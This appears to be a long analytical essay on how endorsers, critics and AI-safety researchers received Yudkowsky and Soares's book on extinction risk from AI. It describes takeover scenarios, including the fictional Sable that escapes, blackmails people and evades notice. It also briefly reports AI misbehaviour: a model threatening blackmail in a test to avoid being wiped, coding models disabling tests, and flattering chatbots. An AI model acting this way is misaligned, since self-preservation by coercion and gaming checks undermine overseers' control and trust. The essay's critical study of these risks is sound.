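Hedges are easy to cut when publicists shorten blurbs. MIRI's *Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a selection from the full set of blurbs, omits Spaulding's remark that readers don't have to agree with the book and Schneier's sentence about skeptics and believers. The home page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book also omits both. But MIRI doesn't seem to have been trying to hide disagreement, since the selection keeps Shanahan's statement that he is skeptical and removes the 70% figure from Kokotajlo's blurb, leaving only his recommendation.

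Aaronson's endorsement left out the most of what he thought, as readers can see from the full comments on Yudkowsky and Soares's draft that he posted on his blog. He isn't nearly as confident of doom as they are. He doubts that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the way their argument needs. He also suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow down their scenario, in which self-replicating nanotechnology covers the Earth within hours or days. But he thought that even someone who agreed with "only a quarter" of the book would probably want governments to be more cautious after reading it.

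On MIRI's page, Aaronson says that he would like everyone who cares about the future to read the book. In his post, that sentence begins "So regardless of how much they agree or disagree", words that both MIRI and the publisher leave out. The publisher also prints his line about government caution, but omits the words about agreeing with a quarter and has him say that governments should change course "immediately", a word he didn't use in that sentence of his post. Aaronson may have approved these changes, but the publisher's version still sounds more like agreement than his post does.

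He also wrote on his blog that he wanted more regulation for AI safety and transparency, and more research on alignment. Those are much milder measures than a worldwide halt.

### What MIRI concludes from the blurbs

Soares wrote that the blurbs felt like "unusual evidence that the world is ready to talk about this problem openly". He concluded that people who work on AI policy should state their fears bluntly instead of proposing mild rules and hoping to seem reasonable. He had argued about this with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it was too timid for anyone to see that it was about extinction.

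When the endorsements came in, this friend told Soares that they were "slightly breaking" the friend's model of the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. The friend's reaction is better evidence than Soares's own enthusiasm because the friend had disagreed with him. But the friend was judging the endorsements MIRI received, not the refusals, and remained unsure whether a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

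MIRI's inference conflates respected people's public support for discussing extinction risk from AI with a belief that the risk is high. The blurbs are good evidence of the support but weak evidence of the belief. In its summer newsletter, MIRI named six endorsers to show how well advance copies had been received: Schneier, Spaulding, Shanahan, Wolfsthal, Church and Bernanke. Of these, only Wolfsthal and Church come close to affirming the thesis.

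The numbers for national security have the same problem. Soares counted only Shanahan's statement as qualified, so Spaulding's must be one of the five he counted as strong praise, even though she tells readers they needn't agree. Six favorable replies out of seven is still a remarkable rate for a book with this title, but it measures willingness to recommend the book, and the rate of agreement must be lower.

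Selection weakens book endorsements as evidence more than it weakens job references. Employers learn something from references even though the applicant chose them, because only a few people know the applicant's work well and it would be telling if none of them had anything good to say. An author can ask hundreds of people, most of whom have no special knowledge of the subject. If enough of them get a copy, some will like almost any competent book.

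To its credit, MIRI mostly asked people whose endorsement would help, whether or not they seemed likely to agree. One employee had expected Bernanke, Church, Schneier, Shanahan and Spaulding to dislike the argument and decline. People who work in AI are best placed to judge the argument, and elected officials are best placed to act on it, but most of those the authors asked declined to comment. Their silence is hard to interpret, because an AI researcher may think the book is wrong or may have an employer who would object to a blurb. The private praise from politicians supports MIRI's belief that people are more concerned than they admit, but it also shows that many politicians weren't ready to voice that concern publicly.

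### Does the title make an endorsement mean more?

Supporters of the book can reasonably reply that its endorsements are more informative than those for a book with a vague, inoffensive title. Readers ignore most blurbs because writing one usually carries almost no risk. A blurb for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could make a former official look like a crank, so someone who accepts that risk probably takes the subject seriously. People who work on AI safety had also tried for years to get endorsements from people like these for other projects and had mostly failed.

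Endorsing a book with an alarming title can hurt someone's reputation, but endorsers can limit the damage by choosing their words. If anyone mocks Spaulding, she can point out that she never endorsed the prediction. Grimes and Bannon risk little by saying something startling, while Bernanke and Shanahan have reputations for sober judgment to protect, and they wrote much more cautiously. Their willingness to endorse a book with this title is therefore some evidence that they think the extinction risk is worth discussing, but little evidence about whether they expect everyone to die.

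The blurbs also can't show that opinion had changed by 2025, because nobody had asked the same people to endorse the same argument earlier. Bernanke, for example, might have written the same 19 words in 2016 if someone had sent him a good book making the same argument.

### The endorsements of *Superintelligence*

Famous people were recommending a book about the dangers of AI more than ten years before MIRI's campaign. On August 3, 2014, Elon Musk tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). He also hoped that humans weren't just the "biological boot loader" (a small program that starts a larger one) for digital superintelligence, but said this looked increasingly probable. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical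 Intelligence* reports that Gates told Musk in a 2015 conversation that he took the risk just as seriously and would "highly recommend" the book.

Musk and Gates committed themselves to more than Bernanke or Spaulding did, because each gave his own view of the danger. They also spoke in public rather than writing jacket blurbs, so their words are less likely to reflect a favor to the author. Promoters later chose which remarks to repeat. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, quoted Musk's advice to be "super careful with AI" but left out his comparison with nuclear weapons. This omission made the endorsement sound calmer, while some of the cuts to the blurbs for *If Anyone Builds It* made endorsements sound more like agreement.

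Experts in the field also endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research, said that every intelligent person should read it. Russell, in a blurb reproduced by the online shop Desertcart, said it makes a persuasive case that AI's future impact may be the most important issue humanity has ever faced. But *Superintelligence* was easier to endorse than *If Anyone Builds It* because its title is neutral, it gives no date for the danger, and it mainly recommends research. Musk and Gates could therefore recommend it without seeming to oppose the technology industry.

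As these earlier recommendations show, technology billionaires and leading computer scientists were already willing to call AI a grave danger in 2014 and 2015, so the 2025 blurbs look less like a sudden change in what prominent people will say. The newer kind of support in 2025 came from former security officials and a former central banker, who mostly said that the subject deserves a hearing.

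## How did the press review them?

Critics disagreed about *If Anyone Builds It*, and many had mixed views. Some enjoyed the book but thought it was wrong. Others found the danger believable but the proposed treaty hopeless. A tally of good and bad reviews would miss this, so it is better to ask whether each reviewer thought the book was well written, whether they thought the argument was right, and whether they thought governments could carry out a halt.

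### The verdicts

The trade press published the first reviews, which are short and help booksellers and librarians decide what to stock. One bookseller's listing for Yudkowsky and Soares's book dates the Kirkus review to July 1, 2025, and the Publishers Weekly review to July 21. The Kirkus reviewer found the book accessible on how AI works and persuasive that time is short, but thought it unrealistic to hope that world leaders would agree on the problem or cooperate on a solution. The Publishers Weekly reviewer wrote that the book's warning "deserves to be reckoned with", but found some of the parables weak and "precious few opposing viewpoints". Booklist gave the book a starred review and called it a "fire alarm" that people should take seriously whatever they think of its conclusions.

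Some newspapers and magazines were much harsher. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in a *New York Times* review that also covered Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker called it rambling, condescending and shallow, though he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere. Grace Byron, in a *Washington Post* review excerpted in the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, thought the parables sometimes read like gibberish and the authors sounded like "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". In *The end is nigh*, a review for the British edition of *The Spectator*, Ball (2025) likened the parables to a school play about road safety. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review for the *New Statesman*, Watkins (2025) wrote that this was "not a serious book", though he liked the story about Sable, the fictional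 AI that wipes out humanity.

Other critics enjoyed the book but weren't convinced. Ian Leslie wrote in *The Observer* that it was "a lot of fun", but he doubted both that superintelligence is imminent and that it would probably kill everyone. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found it extremely readable but "fatally flawed". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of today's AI, found it thoughtful and entertaining in the *Times Literary Supplement* but advised reading it with "an immense amount of salt". In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he summarized his verdict as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that he instinctively felt the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but he couldn't be sure.

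Tom Whipple of *The Times* of London and Kevin Canfield of the *San Francisco Chronicle* gave Yudkowsky and Soares's book its warmest newspaper reviews. Whipple found its claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicts, and Canfield thought its arguments were powerful. In *The Guardian*, David Shariatmadari wrote that the book was clear and that anyone who cares about the future should read it. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) said that Yudkowsky and Soares argued compellingly but were too confident. Paul Wood called the book important in *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, published in *The Spectator*'s World edition. *The New Yorker* included it in a list of the year's best books so far.

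The table below shows the results for the 17 reviews on the three questions. In the middle column, "mixed" means the reviewer took the danger seriously but did not share the authors' near-certainty. "Unclear" means the reviewer gave no definite verdict.

| Review | Well written? | Argument right? | Halt feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Booklist | Unclear | Mixed | Unclear |
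| Publishers Weekly | Mixed | Mixed | Unclear |
| Marche, New York Times | No | No | Unclear |
| Becker, *The Atlantic* | No | No | Unclear |
| Byron, Washington Post | No | Mixed | No |
| Levy, *Wired* | Unclear | Mixed | No |
| Canfield, San Francisco Chronicle | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Wood, *Spectator* (World edition) | Unclear | Mixed | Yes |
| Ball, *Spectator* (British edition) | No | No | No |
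| Whipple, *The Times* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shariatmadari, *The Guardian* | Yes | Mixed | Unclear |
| Leslie, *The Observer* | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Aron, *New Scientist* | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Marcus, *Times Literary Supplement* | Yes | Mixed | Unclear |
| Watkins, *New Statesman* | Mixed | Unclear | Unclear |
| UnHerd | Yes | Mixed | Unclear |

Seven reviewers praised the writing and four disliked it. Three accepted the argument, five rejected it, and eight took a position in between. Of the six who gave a clear view on whether a halt could work, five thought it couldn't.

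These seventeen reviews are a small, hand-picked sample. It overrepresents famous English-language publications and often-quoted reviews, which are probably more colorful than average. Some scores rest on a sentence or two, and another reader could reasonably set several of them one step higher or lower.

Of the seven reviewers who praised the writing, only Whipple and the Kirkus reviewer accepted the argument, while Aron and Leslie rejected it. None of the four who disliked the writing was persuaded. Perhaps bad prose makes an argument harder to accept, or perhaps readers who reject an argument are more easily irritated by its prose. Elsewhere, the reviewer for an AI policy newsletter, in Transformer's *Book Review*, called the book "a chore to read" but still thought it should be a wake-up call.

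The trade reviews were more favorable than the rest, and none of the three reviewers rejected the argument. Trade reviewers have to tell librarians whether people will want to read a book, and a frightening, accessible one is easy to recommend on that basis. Advertisements sometimes leave out their reservations. Penguin Australia, for example, quotes Publishers Weekly's praise for the "urgent clarion call" but not its complaints about the parables and the missing opposing views.

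Six of the seven reviews that praised the writing appeared in British publications, while the reviewers in the New York Times, the Washington Post and *The Atlantic* all disliked it. This may reflect the editors' choice of critics more than national taste. The two editions of *The Spectator* published nearly opposite verdicts within a month. *The Atlantic* chose Becker, who had just published *More Everything Forever*, his own attack on the same circle of futurists. The political scientist Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, thought the book deserved Becker's "scathing" review. Becker knew the subject well, but the editors could probably have predicted his opinion from his own book.

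### The argument or the authors?

Some reviewers spent most of their space on Yudkowsky himself. Watkins covers his childhood, his Harry Potter fan fiction, his early funding from the investor Peter Thiel and the death of his nineteen-year-old brother, but gives the book's argument only about a paragraph. He concludes that Yudkowsky was really writing about his fear of death, and admits that he can't tell readers whether AI will one day kill everyone. Before discussing the book, Ball connects Yudkowsky to the leader of a violent cult and to Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm in Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency business. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* presents AI doomerism as a cover for eugenics.

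This approach has some merit. Most readers can't judge claims about machine learning themselves, and an author's history and friends are relevant to whether they should trust him. But that matters only to the extent that readers are relying on Yudkowsky's word. The argument that developers don't understand the systems they grow, for instance, is no weaker because he makes it, and explaining why he believes it doesn't show whether it is true.

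Marche wrote mostly about the book's style. When he did criticize its substance, he wrongly claimed that Yudkowsky and Soares never define "superintelligence" or "intelligence". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom Zvi quotes, pointed out that they define one on page 4 and the other on page 20.

Marcus dealt with the argument most directly. He agreed that a rogue AI is possible, that nobody has solved alignment, that solving it is important and very hard, and that governments should worry more than they do. He set out the book's case as three premises: superintelligence will come, it will seek to eliminate all humans, and people can stop it only by not building it. He mostly accepted the first premise but thought the other two were much weaker. He argued that today's AIs have shown no malice and that a war between people and a superintelligence could go either way.

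Zvi, who supports the book, replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the second premise isn't what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They expect the AI to be indifferent to people and to have other uses for the planet. Zvi is right, so a lack of malice in current systems is no reassurance against the danger they describe. On the third premise, Zvi pointed out that a large *chance* of a superintelligence winning is already an excellent reason not to build one. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than the book's title, which says that everyone will die.

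Aron's main objection, at least in Zvi's account of the *New Scientist* review, concerned whether machines can want anything. UnHerd's reviewer dismissed this dispute, arguing that a chess program protects its king and tries to checkmate yours, and you still have to play against it whether or not you call that "wanting" to win. The same reviewer took more interest in the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who rejects the comparison between training and evolution. Pope thinks that training an AI is more like the way a person learns, so strange and dangerous goals are unlikely to develop. Yet Pope and a colleague, Nora Belrose, who call themselves optimists, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. The reviewer asked whether anyone would play Russian roulette with a hundred-chamber revolver, and wanted to read a chapter-by-chapter rebuttal by the head of an AI company.

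### "There is no scientific evidence"

Becker mainly complained that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make an evidence-based scientific case. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, made the same complaint, saying that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Rod Brooks, an MIT roboticist whom Wood interviewed, called the story of Sable "crap". He said that nobody knows how to make these systems intelligent, and that if a killer robot is chasing you, you can just shut the door.

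Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, because the first failure of a real superintelligence may leave no chance to try again. They compare this to launching a space rocket, which never behaves quite as it did in the lab. They also say they are predicting the outcome and not the steps leading to it. And they don't think an AI needs a robot body. Mark Huntington, a physician who reviewed their book for the journal *Family Medicine*, reports their argument that an AI would be no more "stuck in a computer" than people are stuck in their brains.

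The rocket comparison explains why direct evidence is missing, but it can't replace it. If nobody can test the crucial step, the natural conclusion is that we should be very unsure about it, yet the title expresses no doubt. Being very unsure whether everyone will die is still bad enough, and it doesn't justify the confident reassurance that some critics offer. Brooks's remark about intelligence also looks less convincing now. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of a model called Mythos because it was so good at hacking.

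There is indirect evidence, though people disagree about how much it proves. Wood describes an experiment in which testers told the chatbot Claude Opus 4 that its servers would be wiped at 5 p.m. and let it find planted emails about an executive's affair. Claude threatened to expose him. This shows that a model can take harmful steps nobody asked for, at least in a staged situation, but not that a more capable model would do so reliably or succeed.

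Ball put the evidence problem in what seems to me its most useful form for a general reader.

Ball accepts that AI has progressed faster than expected and that nobody fully understands how current models reason. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't show why safeguards would inevitably fail. They do give reasons, including the point about having only one chance, but those reasons support the claim that safeguards could easily fail much better than the claim that they will.

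Marcus also objected that the AI in the Sable story has to complete a long string of unlikely steps, such as making weapons, blackmailing people and escaping notice, which makes the story as a whole very unlikely. For example, a plan with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works only about 11% of the time. Zvi replied that the AI in the story pursues many plans at once and keeps backups. With ten independent plans like the one in the example, at least one would work about 68% of the time.

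But the plans are independent only if stopping one doesn't affect the others. If people notice the first failed attempt and shut down every large data center, all ten fail together. Marcus expects people to unite and fight back once they know what they are facing, and Zvi thinks they won't. They disagree about human politics, which can't be settled with arithmetic.

### "They have been wrong before"

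Truthdig reports that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky said his own team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010", which did not happen. Lawfare's review recalls that in 2022 he announced a strategy of "death with dignity" and wrote that survival was "unattainable". Given this record, a skeptic can fairly question his next forecast.

The book's answer, as far as it has one, is again that Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome but not how it will come about. The early forecast also dates from before Yudkowsky came to oppose building a superintelligence, and his admirers count that change of mind in his favor.

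His record is a good reason to ignore his dates but a much weaker reason to reject a claim that begins with "if", because a superintelligence that arrives in 2060 could be just as deadly as one that arrives in 2030. The date still matters a lot for the remedy. If superintelligence is fifty years away, researchers have time to work on alignment, and the case for stopping everything now is much weaker. Soares has also made a checkable forecast. He told Wood his best guess is that someone born today is more likely to be killed by AI than to graduate from high school, which puts the disaster within about eighteen years.

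### "It distracts from real problems"

Aron thought people would do better to work on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. Brooks worried more about the machine-written junk filling software and everyday life.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every other problem also goes unsolved if everyone is dead. The two medical reviewers seem to have taken this argument seriously. Euan Lawson, the editor of the *British Journal of General Practice*, opened his review with a list of other things to worry about, from war to the state of the health service, and said it almost made him blush to write out such a melodramatic thesis. Huntington simply listed extinction by AI alongside climate change and nuclear war as a concern for family doctors and their patients.

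The objection is weak as a claim about attention, since a society can work on climate change and AI at the same time. Scott Aaronson, who endorsed the book, offered Wood a better version of the objection. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at "2 percent or higher", but thinks this risk has to be weighed against other dangers that AI might help with, and against the hundreds of millions of people dying of cancer and other diseases that it might help cure. Two percent of eight billion people is 160 million, so on these numbers a long halt could plausibly lead to as many deaths as it prevents. The case for a halt is much stronger for anyone who thinks the risk is 25%, or who counts the generations that would never be born.

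### "The remedy is impossible"

The most widely shared objection was that the proposed solutions were unlikely to be adopted. Levy found them even less likely than software murdering everyone. Aaronson told Wood that shutting AI down now was far outside what politicians would consider and was "not going to happen".

Ball went further and argued that military enforcement of a ban could itself destroy the world. He asked whether China would stand by while the United States bombed North Korea over a data center, and he thought the plan had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war.

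Soares, who regards force as a last resort, told Wood that states should be prepared to use it even against a nuclear-armed rogue state: "You have to, because otherwise you die." The book also draws on the Cold War. In Huntington's summary, the superpowers avoided nuclear war because even the winner would have lost, and a race to superintelligence would likewise have no winner.

The Cold War comparison works only if governments believe the danger is real. Every leader in 1962 knew what a hydrogen bomb did. If the leaders of China and the United States were equally sure that a superintelligence would kill them, neither would want to build one, and they might well tolerate a strike on a third country that tried. But if one of them thinks the danger is exaggerated, that government would see an attack on a data center as an ordinary act of war, which makes Ball's worry a serious one. The feasibility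 of a halt therefore depends on how persuasive the argument is, and most of these reviewers weren't fully persuaded.

Whether governments can stop AI is also a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A critic who shows that a treaty is hopeless gives people reason to despair but doesn't show that they are safe. Whipple, for example, believed the warning and saw no way out.

### The reviews of *Superintelligence*

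Critics had nearly the opposite reaction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, complaining about the prose but respecting the argument. Clive Cookson of the *Financial Times* found the language sometimes opaque, but thought Bostrom had shown convincingly that society should start thinking about how to give future machines good values. Tom Chivers of the *Daily Telegraph* found the book hard to read but worth the effort. One academic reviewer liked the style and praised Bostrom for avoiding jargon.

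Reviewers of Bostrom's book already had doubts about the evidence. *The Economist* noted that he spent much of it on speculation built on plausible conjecture, but still called the book valuable. Caspar Henderson wrote in *The Guardian* that even the best machines of the day were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that hopes of machines overtaking people had first collapsed in the 1960s. He still thought it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility.

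The change at *Reason* is the most striking. In 2014 its reviewer, Ronald Bailey, thought Bostrom made a strong case that controlling a superintelligence was the "essential task of our age". In 2025 the magazine told readers that superintelligent AI was not coming to kill them and that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to outlaw promising progress.

Bostrom's milder demands made his book easier to endorse, and they probably helped with critics too. A libertarian magazine was bound to dislike the worldwide ban that *If Anyone Builds It* calls for. Bostrom was also much less certain of disaster. A critic who believed only that the risk deserved hard thought could fully agree with him, but would be rejecting the title of *If Anyone Builds It*.

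Style can't be the whole explanation, because Bostrom also used a fable, though he didn't begin every chapter with one. His is about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a servant before working out how to tame it, and he put the owl on his cover.

By 2025 the subject was also much less remote. When *The Economist* called Bostrom's question worth thinking about "even if the prospect of actually doing so seems remote", few people's jobs or investments depended on the answer. Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It* were writing about an industry whose products their readers used every day.

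### Did the tone change in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems. If reviewers had rejected the book because its scenarios seemed far-fetched, those incidents might have made them less critical. There is little evidence either way, and it comes from writers who may already have been sympathetic.

Comparing the two physicians comes closest to a fair comparison. Lawson, writing in October 2025, was almost embarrassed to state the thesis. Huntington, whose review appeared in the seventh 2026 issue of *Family Medicine*, was comfortable enough to recommend the thesis to his profession as a health matter. He found the book's tone "not shrill", unlike the predictions that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. But Huntington doesn't mention the incidents, and medical journals take a while to publish, so he may well have finished writing before they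 happened. The two doctors may also differ in temperament.

The mid-year essay in Dispatches is more alarmed in tone than almost anything in the table. Its author thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares have made a "very convincing" case and states that AIs "definitely 'want' things", which Aron had disputed about nine months earlier. But the author is an opponent of AI who objects just as strongly to chatbot romances and machine-made music. The essay also relies on misbehavior that critics already knew about in 2025, such as blackmail in tests. The events that clearly shaped it were political ones and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos.

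The new books of 2026 don't help much in judging how the press receives arguments about extinction risk. Lovely's *Obsolete* came out at the start of summer, and its publisher's page promises a "refreshing reset" of the debate. Even glowing reviews would be hard to compare with those of *If Anyone Builds It*, because Lovely spends much of the book on jobs and corporate power, and a critic on the left could love it without accepting that AI might kill everyone. Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* is even harder to use, because a critic of an inside history mainly has to judge whether the reporting is good.

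A better test would be for the critics of 2025 to review *If Anyone Builds It* again. Levy's second review would be the most interesting. He mentioned a study of an AI contemplating blackmail when he explained why he couldn't rule out the catastrophe, so he was already open to letting the behavior of real systems change his mind. Watkins has less reason to reconsider, since he never claimed to know whether AI was dangerous.

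## How did people who study AI risk respond?

Some of the most detailed criticism of *If Anyone Builds It* came from people who think AI might kill everyone. Many are effective altruists or belong to the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on LessWrong. Their main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares tried to show that AI will kill everyone but showed only that it might.

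Five reviewers cover most of the ground:

- Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, a magazine that she edits and many rationalists read.
- Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they turn out to be hostile. He used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares.
- Darren McKee wrote *Uncontrollable*, a primer for the same general readers.
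- Scott Alexander, the blogger, supplied one of the book's blurbs and has made grants for AI safety work.
- Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, wrote The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

| Reviewer | Chance of extinction | A worldwide halt | Good for newcomers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier | Unacceptably high, but not certain | Calls the chip limits draconian | Can't judge, but finds it incoherent |
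| Shlegeris | High with today's methods in today's world | Prefers smaller steps | Yes, apart from the last part |
| McKee | Serious, but the book's case is too thin | Prefers rules for safe development | Prefers his own book |
| Alexander | Catastrophe below 25% | Leans toward smaller steps | Yes |
| Piper | Unsure | Would forbid companies to build superintelligence, but doubts the world will agree to a ban | Worth reading, but frustrating |

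### Might or will?

Alexander wrote that most people in AI safety, himself included, see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance that AI turns on humanity catastrophically. He put MIRI's own figure at around 95 to 99 percent. Zvi reported a similar estimate in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies* (2025), writing that the book's authors give humanity about a 0.5 to 2 percent chance of survival. Zvi is one of the book's strongest supporters, but he would add "probably" to its claim that everyone dies.

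Shlegeris explained most clearly where he thinks the missing step is. As he reconstructs it, the argument runs:

1. If anyone built a superintelligence with today's techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. The real thing may come decades from now, after researchers have spent years working with powerful AI and watching it go wrong.
3. Those differences won't change the outcome.
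4. So everyone will die.

Shlegeris is sympathetic to the first claim and rejects the third. He thinks there will be many chances to reduce the risk in the years before superintelligence, and he complained that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing about this. He also objected that they switch between the careful version of their thesis, which is about current techniques, and the version on the cover.

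Piper found two hidden premises in the book's argument. The first is that nobody will soon be able to build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions but has no long-term goals of its own. The second is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. She thinks most intelligent disagreement with the book concerns the first premise, because people imagine a much better ChatGPT rather than a new kind of creature. But she pointed out that companies are also trying to build agents that act on their own.

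She fully accepted that a superintelligence could defeat people, and gave what she considers a better argument for it than the book's comparisons with animals and old armies. She said her five-year-old can't fool her about spilled superglue because he doesn't know which clues reveal what happened, and people trying to trap a superintelligence would fail in the same way. She was less sure that its goals would be deadly. Companies can't reliably stop chatbots from flattering users or mishandling a suicidal teenager, but they have trained models to answer "what's 2+2?" correctly every time. She didn't know whether instilling good values would be more like the first problem or the second, and the book didn't help her decide.

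McKee thought the book was too short to support its claim. The audiobook runs a little over six hours, while his own runs more than ten, and he found that chapters kept ending just as the argument was getting started. Yudkowsky and Soares put many of their answers to objections online, but McKee doubted that many readers would follow the links.

Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI safety, defended the authors' confidence. In a comment that Zvi collected, he wrote that they may be overconfident, but that hiding how sure they are would be a disservice to the world. That is a good defense against the complaint that they sound too alarming, but it doesn't supply the step that Shlegeris found missing.

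### The deep-learning objection

Collier made a more personal charge, that Yudkowsky can't change his mind. He worked out most of his case between 2005 and 2008, before deep learning (the training of large neural networks) transformed AI. At the time he expected programmers to design an AI by hand, and for years he doubted that neural networks would get far, a doubt he now admits was a mistake. Collier wrote that the technology turned out to be completely different but that he still came to the same conclusion.

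Collier's best example is the claim that companies grow AIs rather than design them. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a reason to expect AIs to have alien goals. But in 2006 Yudkowsky expected alien goals even from AIs that people designed. According to Collier, he thought then that an AI's values would change suddenly as it rewrote itself into a superintelligence. If that is the real danger, it hardly matters how companies make the earlier, weaker models.

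Collier added that deep learning offers some reassurance, because models learn from human writing, which is full of human values. Their misbehavior has often been easy to understand too. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps its customers. The book's example of an alien mind is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up the journalist Kevin Roose's marriage, but Collier thought its jealousy looked rather human. By 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and outbursts like Sydney's were very rare. She doubted that the fixes for such behavior would work on far more capable systems, but thought a book that describes the problem should mention them.

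Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote the fullest reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agreed that the basic danger doesn't depend on how an AI works inside. He said the book discusses current models because readers know them and because they show how little developers understand what they have made. He also disputed Collier's account of the history. As he remembers it, the old worry was that nobody knew how to write good values into a machine or design a process that would find them, and sudden changes during self-improvement were never the whole problem.

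Harms also quoted a recent remark by Yudkowsky that shows he has partly changed his mind. Yudkowsky used to worry about near misses, such as an AI that valued love and happiness but not music or freedom. He now thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. Training might produce something that resembles a human value in familiar situations, but in new situations the AI's preferred way of satisfying it could be nothing like what people wanted.

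This is a good answer to the complaint that the conclusion hasn't changed. If nobody could write good values by hand in 2006 and nobody can reliably train them in now, the worry is the same for both technologies. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about selective evidence. Harms listed newer failures, including a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler and coding models that quietly disabled tests, and offered to bet that alignment researchers don't consider the problem solved even for current models. He would probably win, but Collier had claimed only that existing techniques are fairly good at preventing open hostility. Someone who read only the book would still not learn this.

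Other informed readers shared Collier's impression. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as trying to adopt a broader way of thinking, closer to that of mainstream AI researchers, but repeatedly sounding as if they still thought in the old way.

### Does the case need a sudden jump?

Collier also argued that the book's case depends on a "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She replied that if AI improves gradually, researchers can practice on weaker systems and learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has now been between the two for years.

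Harms answered that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, and that they designed their story to show this. Sable, the AI in the story, can't improve itself much until after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares also say the outcome would be the same if there were thousands of AIs waiting for the right moment, rather than one. Gradual progress can also be fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Alexander helped write, extends existing trends and arrives at an explosion of machine intelligence within a few years.

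He compared the one try to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, which would help, but they would still have only one chance. Similarly, he thinks work on current AIs is useful but nowhere near sufficient.

Collier replied under his post, agreeing that her wording had been careless. *Asterisk*'s text now refers to a fast takeoff where Harms had quoted her as writing "intelligence explosion". But she still thought the story needed a big jump, because Sable first works out how to escape when engineers leave it thinking for sixteen hours overnight. Another commenter said she had misread the scene, since earlier versions of Sable may have had the same ideas but not been clever enough to carry them out, and the engineers had made the technical advances themselves.

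According to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context made the Sable in its YouTube retelling more like a scaled-up version of current language models. Its Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, whereas the book's Sable reasons in raw numbers as one enormous mind. AI in Context wanted to show that a dangerous scenario doesn't need a major breakthrough in design. Because the retelling is fiction, it can show that the story is coherent without such a breakthrough, but not that events would go that way.

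Collier made a better point about what it takes to conquer the world. Biologists had told her that the kind of bioengineering in these stories would need many rounds of slow laboratory experiments, however clever the planner. She expects a long period when AIs surpass human experts but can't overthrow humanity alone, and what happens then would depend on how people respond. Harms had defined the "it" in the title as a misaligned superintelligence *capable of taking over the world*. That definition makes any failure more or less automatically final. But it doesn't establish that the first superintelligence will be that powerful, or that people will have learned too little by the time one is.

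Even some of Collier's critics agreed with part of this. Ladish thought she had misdescribed the authors' views, but he agreed that Yudkowsky had been quite wrong about the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein. AIs in that gap might help researchers solve alignment before stronger ones arrive. Zvi called this possibility a major source of hope, though he expects the period to last years rather than decades.

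### Can anyone test the thesis?

In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu extended the complaint about evidence. They called the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and were disappointed to find theory and parables where they had expected evidence. They argued that its thesis can't be tested, because nothing that happens before the catastrophe seems to count against it. Believers can treat a model's blackmail in an experiment as a warning, and can explain years of good behavior by saying that models are still too weak to rebel or clever enough to wait.

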